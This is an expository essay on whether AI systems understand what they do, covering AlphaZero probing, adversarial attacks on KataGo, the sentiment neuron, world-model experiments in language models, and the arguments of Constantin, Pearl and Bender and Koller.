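Another objection is that success at board games is weak evidence of ability at open-ended tasks. The October paper states that the method applies most directly to games in which nothing is hidden and one player's gain is the other's loss. Marcus added that Go and chess involve no chance, and that a game such as Diplomacy requires forming alliances and guessing what other people intend. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported that researchers were struggling to apply such systems outside games.

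In training, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. This was possible only because a computer can apply the rules of chess almost instantly and determine the winner with certainty. By contrast, a doctor can't treat the same patient in many different ways and compare the results, and no rule scores a business plan or a friendship.

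So the 2017 results were weak evidence about most of the work that people do. But a computer can also check the results of some tasks outside games, for example by running tests on a program or using proof-checking software on a proof. A system can practise these tasks on a large scale without human examples, so the objection is weaker for them.

### Human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Match results can't show whether AlphaZero represents anything like the concepts that chess players use. A language model might pick up human concepts from human text, but AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it must have learned any such concepts by playing against itself.

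In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the program. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, defined each concept as a calculation that a computer can perform on a position. Some came from Stockfish, which has formulas for things like material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety. The team wrote another 116 themselves, including ones for forks and pins.

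They then trained probes to predict each concept from the network's internal activity. A probe multiplies each of the 16,384 numbers in one layer by a weight and adds up the results. For a concept that varies continuously, such as mobility, they trained it on 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on 30,000 others:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here *c_m* is the true value of the concept in position *m*, *g_m* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

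A probe might score well only because the concept is easy to calculate from the board, or because the probe is flexible enough to fit anything. The researchers therefore also trained probes to predict concepts from the raw board, and to predict random numbers in place of a concept. Many concepts were easier to predict from the inner layers than from the raw board, so the network had evidently done part of the calculation.

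Many of the concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. Its value estimates mainly followed material at first, and king safety and mobility became important much later. A second training run developed very similarly.

McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe finds only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the network uses a concept to choose its moves. The probes' predictions were also often incomplete, so AlphaZero's version of a concept may differ from the human one.

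*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack. It used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then extracted candidate concepts from the network's activity on them. It kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it and a mathematical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested that the concept was new.

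Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied the concepts through puzzles and illustrative parts of AlphaZero's search, to confirm that people can understand and apply them. Teaching is a useful check on probing, because a chance correlation in the network's activity would not help a chess player. But four players are a small group, and the method could find only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the network's activity.

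### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues) tested KataGo against the kind of opponent that the 2017 matches lacked. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and is trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights.

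The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This adversary won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early, and the same adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

A new adversary, trained against the protected version, found a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

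Search is measured in visits, which correspond to the simulations described above. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human player, yet the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary isn't good at Go, and amateurs beat it easily. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

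### How well defences have worked

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a later version that used just 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47 percent of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

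Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One of the others ran for nine rounds. In each round, the Go program trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against the improved program. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for large groups.

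The table shows how often a newly trained adversary won with some form of the ring attack.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Program after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

These defences helped somewhat. The program from the arms race lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 percent at 4,096. But none of the defences stopped every new attack, and training an adversary often took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program. Another adversary exposed a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

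The transformer failed too, so convolution is probably not the cause, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself meets opponents with the same weaknesses. If the network misjudges an endangered ring as safe, neither side attacks it, and the training games then reinforce the error.

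### How both findings can be true

The probes and the adversaries tested different positions. McGrath and colleagues drew positions at random from human games and measured average accuracy. An adversary searches for the rare positions where the network is most wrong, so a network can represent a concept accurately in nearly all ordinary positions and still fail badly in a few strange ones. The findings also come from different games, and evidence that a chess network represents king safety well doesn't show that a Go network can judge a ring of stones.

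The ring attack suggests what such a partial concept might look like. KataGo judges whether ordinary groups are safe better than any person can, so it must represent safety in some way. But it probably relies on surface cues that work in normal play, much as checked paper can serve as a cue for hot dogs. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activity differed most clearly in a few parts of one late layer, and training on ring positions changed the same parts in a similar way.

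Search relies on the same network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, so it doesn't remove the weakness. Unless the search goes deep enough to reach the capture, it still misjudges the position. This is also why more search makes KataGo harder to beat but still vulnerable.

By the tests for understanding used here, these programs therefore do well on unfamiliar positions from normal play but poorly on a change that amateurs handle easily. The weakness did little to slow their progress. Professionals had used KataGo for practice since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before they did. Someone who knew about the weakness in 2017 would have been right to doubt that the programs fully understood Go, but wrong to expect their results against ordinary opponents to stall.

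## The sentiment neuron and what prediction teaches a language model

AlphaZero could practise without human examples because the rules of chess determine who has won. Writing has no such rules, but a network can learn by predicting the next character in a text, and nobody has to label anything because the text already contains the correct answer. A network trained this way is called a language model. In April 2017, researchers at OpenAI found that one of these models had also learned to tell praise from complaint, although its training had never required it to.

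### One unit out of 4,096

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a recurrent network trained on Amazon product reviews. The network reads one character at a time and after each one updates 4,096 numbers, one per unit. Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data* lists about 86 million weights. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), training on the 82 million reviews took a month on four graphics processors at 12,500 characters a second, or roughly 32 billion characters in all.

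The researchers then tested the network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a classifier that took a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. It labelled 91.8 percent of the sentences correctly as positive or negative, compared with 90.2 percent for the best earlier system. Earlier systems had trained on 6,920 labelled sentences, but a version of the new classifier matched one of them with only 11 and the best of them with 232.

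The classifier used few of the units, and one of them predicted sentiment well by itself. Its value changed sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous". It also responded to larger pieces of text. In a sentence complaining that most of something "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and again at the end, although "in the film" is neutral.

A language model can also write, by repeatedly choosing a likely next character. When the researchers held the sentiment unit at its positive setting, the network wrote reviews with lines such as "Best hammock ever!" At the negative setting, it wrote "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. Changing the unit changed what the network wrote, which was better evidence of the unit's role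 than a correlation with the labels.

### Later tests of the neuron

OpenAI wrote that the neuron contained almost all of the sentiment signal. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by training classifiers with and without the neuron. On the Stanford sentences, accuracy was 88.5 percent with the neuron alone, 91.8 percent with all the units, and 91.9 percent with all the units except the neuron. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units were usually more accurate than the one that used only the neuron. So the neuron carried most of the signal, but many other units carried it too.

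Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, warn against concluding from such units that networks have human concepts. A unit may become active when a bird's wing is in the picture, yet removing it often makes little difference to how the network classifies birds. Donnelly and Roegiest likewise found that removing the sentiment neuron made little difference to classification. But they removed it only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model intact, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that the neuron affects the text the model writes.

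They also found a weakness much like the one Jia and Liang had found in reading systems. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence cut accuracy from 91.8 to 52.2 percent. When the classifier used each unit's average over the whole sentence instead of its final value, accuracy with the added word was 89.1 percent. The network's earlier states had captured the sentiment, but its final state mostly reflected the most recent text. This is reasonable for a network trained to predict the next character, because the latest sentence is often the best guide to the next one.

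The original researchers also reported limits. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and rose by only a little over one percentage point when the number of labels grew ten-thousandfold. With all the labels it reached 95.2 percent, slightly below the 95.6 percent of a simple classifier that looks only at which short phrases occur. The network had been trained on product reviews and had learned little about hospitality or location. It did even worse at rating the similarity in meaning of picture captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish." The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on product reviews to do better, and suggested training on a wider mix of text.

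### What good prediction requires

Why would a network trained on spelling and word order learn about sentiment at all? Radford and colleagues called this an open question, but they thought it likely that knowing the sentiment of a review helps to predict its text. The error that training reduces shows how. For a text of *T* characters it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

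where *p* is the probability the network gave to the character that actually came next. Suppose the next word of a review is either "great" or "awful", and each is equally common over all reviews. A network that ignores the rest of the review can do no better than 50 percent for each, which costs 1 bit. If the tone so far is a reliable guide nine times out of ten, a network that keeps track of it can bring the average cost down to 0.47 bits. Such choices occur throughout a review, so gradient descent has a reason to form a unit that tracks tone.

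The same reasoning applies to anything that affects what people write. Sutskever later gave the example of a detective novel that breaks off just as the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name reliably, a model would have to keep track of the clues.

But good prediction often requires much less than this. To predict the word after "a waste of time and", a model needs only to have seen the phrase before. The Yelp result shows that short phrases can also be enough to judge the sentiment of a whole review. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, and any column is a legal move until it is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven uses no information about the position, yet all its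 moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions.

A surface cue is enough when the last few words determine what comes next, or when nearly every situation allows the same continuations. It fails when the right continuation depends on something that built up gradually over a long text and that writers could have described in too many ways for a model to memorize. Even then, a model learns only as much about the situation as improves its predictions on its training texts.

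### The Transformer and the GPT models

A recurrent network must process a text in order, which makes training slow, and compress everything it has processed into one set of numbers. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which avoids both constraints. It keeps a separate vector for every word or piece of a word. In each layer, a mechanism called attention computes how relevant each of the other words is to a given word, then adds a mixture of their vectors, weighted by relevance, to that word's own. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the vector for "it" can take in information directly from "trophy". During training, the Transformer can process all the positions in a text at once. It beat the best earlier results in English-to-German translation, and set a single-model record in English-to-French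 after 3.5 days of training on eight processors, a small fraction of the usual computation.

OpenAI combined this design with the lesson of the sentiment neuron in a model it described in June 2018. The model, a Transformer later known as GPT-1, trained for a month on the text of a few thousand books and then briefly on labelled examples of each task. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues point out in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that labelled data is scarce and unlabelled text is plentiful. GPT-1 raised the best score on RACE, a set of school reading-comprehension questions, from 53.3 to 59.0, and on a test of choosing the right ending for a story from 77.6 to 86.5. It fell short of the best earlier systems on a few other tests, including the Stanford sentiment sentences.

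The model could also do some tasks without labelled examples. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method was right about 80 percent of the time. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions improved steadily as it got better at predicting text. OpenAI warned that generalization was still brittle, but saw "significant room for improvement" from more computation and data.

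The next models tested that expectation. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) introduced GPT-2, which was meant to perform many tasks without separate training for each. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, about 2,000 times as many as the sentiment model, and could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained on people's ratings of its answers.

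The sentiment model was weak outside product reviews, but training on broader text produced models that could cope with a much wider range of subjects. This answers one of the 2017 researchers' doubts. Whether these models represent the situations that texts describe is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly in small worlds where they know the right answer.

### Othello boards inside a network

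One of these worlds is the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so predicting legal moves should require some record of the position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or pictures of the board. After 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

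The researchers then trained probes, like those used to look for chess concepts in AlphaZero, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes misread 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26 percent for an untrained network. The researchers also altered the activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. If the network had only memorized common sequences of moves, the probes should have done about as badly as on the untrained network, and altering the activity should not have produced the right moves for an impossible board.

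Vafa and colleagues tested whether two of these networks predict the same legal continuations after different openings that lead to the same position, as a network that represents positions should. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on real tournament games usually failed, although both had done about equally well on the earlier tests. When the researchers forced unusual moves on the tournament network, it failed immediately. Expert players avoid most positions, so their games presumably contain less of the variety a network needs to learn the rules.

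There is also evidence that such networks reliably learn only what they need to know about the board to predict the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them a little further to write out the whole board. The resulting boards often contained errors, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones.

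### A state between Dallas and Austin

Such experiments are harder to do on a large language model because nobody can list the situations it ought to represent. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, using units called features that tend to stand for recognizable things, and traced which features influenced which others.

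One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found that features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin" and contributed to that answer. When they replaced the activity of those features with that of features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on a learned association of "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin", the replacement would have made no difference. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so in this case the model used both the intermediate step and the direct association.

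This is good evidence that a model trained mainly on prediction can combine two facts internally, but it comes from selected examples. The researchers wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Street maps of Manhattan

The taxi experiment that Vegner and colleagues described is the best-known evidence on the other side. Vafa and colleagues, who ran it, trained Transformers to predict the next turn from an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions, with no map. One training set contained shortest routes between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan, and another contained random walks.

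The researchers tested whether a model had a coherent map by taking two routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination, then checking whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. A perfect map would score 1. They also replaced some of the model's turns with other legal ones, as a road closure might force a driver to do, and counted how often the model still produced a valid route. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the random-walk model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the model's own routes, so occasional random errors could not explain the impossible streets in the model's map.

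Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later looked inside the same models in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion about one of them. The last two rows of the table come from their work, and the others come from Vafa and colleagues.

| Measurement | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 100% |
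| Same continuations after equivalent routes (perfect score 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Intersections that can be read from internal activity with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Streets recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 89.2% |

The random-walk model had a nearly complete map, and Beckmann and colleagues showed that it used the map. They altered its internal activity to shift the model's internal representation of the taxi's position from one intersection to another beside the destination. In 93 percent of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn from the new position. It never chose that turn without the alteration, and it chose it in 8 percent of cases when they used a randomly chosen intersection instead.

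Most of the model's errors came from losing track of its location. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so their vectors overlap. On long routes that are still far from the destination, which are very rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at another intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. With frequent hostile detours, though, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 percent.

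The original verdict still holds for the model trained on shortest routes. It found those routes very well but had a poor map, because its training seldom required it to recover from a wrong turn. The two models would have scored equally on an evaluation that used only ordinary routes.

### Orbits without gravity

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts the motion of planets has discovered the law behind it. They trained a Transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect, with an *r*² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different and meaningless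 formula for each sample of solar systems, such as one that depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so it was possible for a model to pass the test.

The Transformer may not have needed Newton's law to predict the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse around its sun. A model given a long stretch of the orbit can fit the ellipse and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

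Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tested this explanation on simpler orbits. They first found that the original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as an unrelated symbol, so it had to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this imperfectly. They used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. A Transformer trained this way on a long history of positions fitted ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the Newtonian force.

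Newton's laws explain the difference. Over a short time step *Δt*, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where *r* is the position relative to the sun, *G* the gravitational constant and *M* the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. Two positions are too few to show the shape of the orbit by eye, so computing the last term is the natural way to improve the prediction.

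Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they chose their changes, an advantage that someone studying an unknown phenomenon would not have. But the changes contain no information about gravity. Their experiment and the taxi models both suggest that a network learns the underlying structure when its training makes that structure the easiest way to predict, and otherwise learns whatever method is easier.

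### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Small networks trained on one kind of data provide limited evidence about general language models. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, tested seven such models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it had to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

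The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to apply the concepts it had defined correctly. On their scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the result of guessing, the models scored 0.55 at recognizing examples and 0.40 at both producing and editing them. The recognition task had two possible answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time, and a score of 0.55 means the models were wrong in about 28 percent of cases.

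The researchers' main point is that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who answers those questions correctly has usually understood the concept. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, the same exam is much weaker evidence of understanding. If a model's correct definitions had predicted its other answers as well as a person's do, that would have been evidence against this concern.

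The study shows that in early 2025, a model's good definition of a concept was weak evidence that it could use the concept. The models still applied the concepts much better than chance, so the study doesn't show that they had no grasp of them. When the researchers asked models to judge their own examples, some often contradicted themselves, while others, including some trained to reason at length, rarely did. This variation suggests that the problem isn't a fixed property of language models.

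### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no amount of such evidence could show that a model had learned meaning from text alone. They defined form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their view, a model trained only on form cannot learn this relation because it never encounters what the speaker intends.

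Bender and Koller's best-known illustration involves two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering one of them. It can keep up small talk. But when that person reports being chased by a bear and asks what to do with a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2 and got useless replies.

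Some replies point out that the octopus overheard only two people, while a large language model is trained on many accounts of bears, written by people who had met them or had advice to give. Current chatbots can answer the bear question sensibly. Bender and Koller could respond that a model may repeat good advice without knowing what a bear is, but then the example no longer shows a difference in behaviour.

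Experiments also show that form carries more information about the world than the argument seems to allow. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which larger language models connected words for compass directions with locations in a simple grid, even when the grid was laid out differently. The random-walk taxi model learned the layout of Manhattan from compass directions and arbitrary labels. Beckmann and colleagues argue that it meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representation: its internal activity has the same structure as the streets, and it uses that structure to choose its turns.

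A defender of Bender and Koller can accept all of this and still object that nothing in the model's training makes its map a map of Manhattan, because the map would fit another city with exactly the same street plan equally well. On this view, a model can learn how things are related but not which things they are. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. A person who has never seen a quark, and could not pick one out, can still learn a good deal about what "quark" means by reading physics.

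Bender and Koller also limited their claim to models trained on form alone. They accepted that a model might learn some meaning from data that included more, such as pictures paired with captions. Many current models train on images as well as text, and on the results of running the programs they write, so the argument applies to them less directly than it did to GPT-2. It is unclear how much contact with the world a model would need before the objection no longer applied.

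## Three arguments that a breakthrough was needed

The experiments of 2017 tested particular networks and could not show what a network a thousand times larger would do. Three critics tried to settle that question by argument. Each argued that human-level intelligence requires something that more data and computation would not supply. Sarah Constantin said it was concepts, Judea Pearl said it was knowledge of causes, and Gary Marcus said it was the ability to manipulate symbols. If any of them was right, that supported the premise the pessimists' forecast most depended on, that a breakthrough was needed.

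### Constantin's argument from concepts

Constantin, a mathematician, published her essay *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* in February 2017. She was answering people who expected bigger versions of existing networks to reach human-level intelligence soon. Her argument, set out as premises, is:

1. People reason with general statements about kinds of things, such as "All men are mortal", and a human-level AI would have to do the same.
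2. Nobody knows how to assign probabilities to such statements in a coherent and general way.
3. Neural networks are restricted probability models, so if nobody can do this with probability models, nobody can do it with networks either.
4. Training will not produce concepts unless people first understand how concepts work.
5. So enlarging present networks will not produce human-level AI, and someone will have to make a conceptual breakthrough.

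An old rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which Constantin doesn't use, shows why general statements are awkward for probability. Suppose all *n* men observed so far were mortal, and every possible rate of mortality seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability that the next *m* men are all mortal is then

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 999 men have died, the rule gives a probability of 1000/1001, or 99.9 percent, that the next man is mortal. The probability that the next 8 billion people are all mortal is only about one in 8 million. Someone who follows the rule is therefore almost certain that the next man is mortal, but also almost certain that "All men are mortal" is false. Other starting assumptions avoid this result, but someone has to choose them and decide what counts as a man.

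That last decision was Constantin's main concern. She distinguished percepts from concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that are similar by some measure, such as all the images that differ only slightly, pixel by pixel, from a certain stick figure. A concept still applies when the form of the data changes. If a new camera produces grey images 128 pixels square instead of 64, each image consists of 16,384 numbers instead of 4,096. The old pixel-by-pixel comparison no longer works, but "man" still means the same thing. Constantin wrote that she once thought she knew how concepts worked, but later decided that she had only been describing high-level percepts.

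Constantin's step from probability models to networks has a gap, because a restricted version of a problem is often easier than the general one. She partly conceded this after a reader pointed out that some methods of calculation come with guarantees for networks without loops but not for probability models in general. She allowed that general statements might be easier to handle in such networks too. The level at which one describes a system also matters. The parts of a computer chip compute only "and", "or" and "not", which Constantin rightly considered too weak to express "All men are mortal", but programs running on the chip can prove theorems about all numbers.

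The argument depends most on the step from "we cannot design it" to "training will not find it". Constantin gave two reasons for it. First, she thought convolutional networks had succeeded at vision because researchers already understood something about images, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and had built it into the design. Second, larger drug-screening programmes and more molecular data had not reliably produced better drugs. She thought very big networks were about as likely to produce human-level AI by accident as very big biological datasets were to produce a cure for cancer by accident.

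Both reasons are weak. Researchers knew that images are mostly smooth, but nobody could have written down what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and networks learned it through training anyway. Evolution produced human concepts before anyone existed who could understand them. The comparison with drugs also leaves out how networks learn. Chemists can rarely tell from a failed trial how to change each atom in a drug, whereas backpropagation computes which direction to change every weight to reduce the error.

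These objections show only that training might find concepts. Whether it does is a question for experiments, as a reader argued on a discussion forum in April 2017. He complained that Constantin had offered no tangible evidence that networks lack concepts. Her evidence was only that people could not write concepts down. He asked which results would surprise someone who believed her, and suggested three:

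- Researchers had averaged a network's internal vectors for faces with glasses and for faces without, and could use the difference to add glasses to a new face.
- Another network had learned to rotate faces, although its training data contained only flat pictures.
- OpenAI had just announced the sentiment neuron.

He also worried that people would redefine "concept" each time a network passed such a test. Another reader replied that networks do learn concepts, but only ones suited to their own task, and that it is a matter of luck whether these are useful for anything else.

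Under Constantin's definition, a concept should survive a change in the data, so it is possible to test whether a network has learned one. The sentiment neuron partly passed this test. It carried over from product reviews to film reviews, but one added word could mislead a classifier built on the network. Later networks provide better examples. AlphaZero developed something like the chess player's idea of king safety, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used an internal representation of Texas to work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Nobody designed either of these, so people don't have to understand a concept before a network can learn it. Still, some models in early 2025 could define a rhyme scheme correctly and then fill in a word that didn't rhyme, so they understood the concept less well than a person who gives the same definition.

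Constantin counted backpropagation as a major advance and convolutional networks as a minor one, and thought human-level AI very unlikely without at least some more minor advances. The Transformer, which appeared four months after her essay, is a minor advance by her standard because it is a new network design that still learns by backpropagation. Enlarging it produced systems that answer questions on almost any subject, which is much more than her argument gave reason to expect. But she had not denied that specialized AI could change the economy, and her claim about human-level AI is harder to test because people disagree about what would qualify as human-level.

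### Pearl on seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's argument has a stronger basis because part of it is mathematics. He is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorted questions into three levels. The lowest is seeing, which covers questions such as "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" The next is doing, as in "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" The highest is imagining, as in "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Under his rule, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

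An invented example shows why. A hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form. Its doctors gave a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | No drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

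A question about seeing is how likely a patient is to recover, given that the records show he took the drug. The answer is 58 percent, compared with 72 percent for a patient who did not take it. A question about doing is how many patients would recover if the hospital gave the drug to everyone. Pearl writes the two probabilities as *P(y|x)* and *P(y|do(x))*. If *x* is taking the drug, *y* is recovery and *z* is severity, then

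$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x) \qquad P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

The formulas differ only in the last term. The formula for seeing uses the mix of mild and severe cases among patients who took the drug, 80 percent of whom had severe cases. The formula for doing uses the mix in the whole hospital, which is half and half. If everyone took the drug, 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 percent would recover. If nobody took it, 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 percent would. So the drug helps, although the patients who took it did worse. Severity is a confounder, something that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

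The records alone don't show which formula to use. Suppose that *z* was blood pressure measured after treatment, that all the numbers were the same, and that nothing else affected who took the drug. Some patients' high blood pressure would then be a result of the drug, and correcting for it would hide part of the harm. The right figures would be 58 percent with the drug and 72 percent without it, so the hospital should stop using the drug. The same table supports opposite advice depending on whether *z* influences the treatment or the treatment influences *z*, and even a million more records with the same proportions would not show which is the case.

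Imagining what would have happened otherwise requires still more information. Suppose a perfect experiment confirms that 50 percent of severe patients recover with the drug and 40 percent without it, and we want to know whether one severe patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway. If the drug never prevents a recovery, then 40 percent of severe patients recover either way and 10 percent only with the drug, so the chance that the drug caused his recovery is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. But perhaps 50 percent recover only with the drug, another 40 percent only without it, and the rest never recover. Then the drug certainly caused his recovery. The experiment would give the same results in both cases, and nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug to find out which is true.

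### Functions and models

From these levels Pearl argued as follows:

1. No amount of passive observation can answer questions about doing or imagining.
2. Deep networks only adjust themselves to fit observed data.
3. So they cannot answer such questions, however much data they have.
4. Human-level intelligence has to answer them.
5. So it requires something else, namely a model of causes.

Pearl noted that people were often surprised to see deep learning on the lowest level, "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". In his view, it makes no difference how sophisticated the fitting is.

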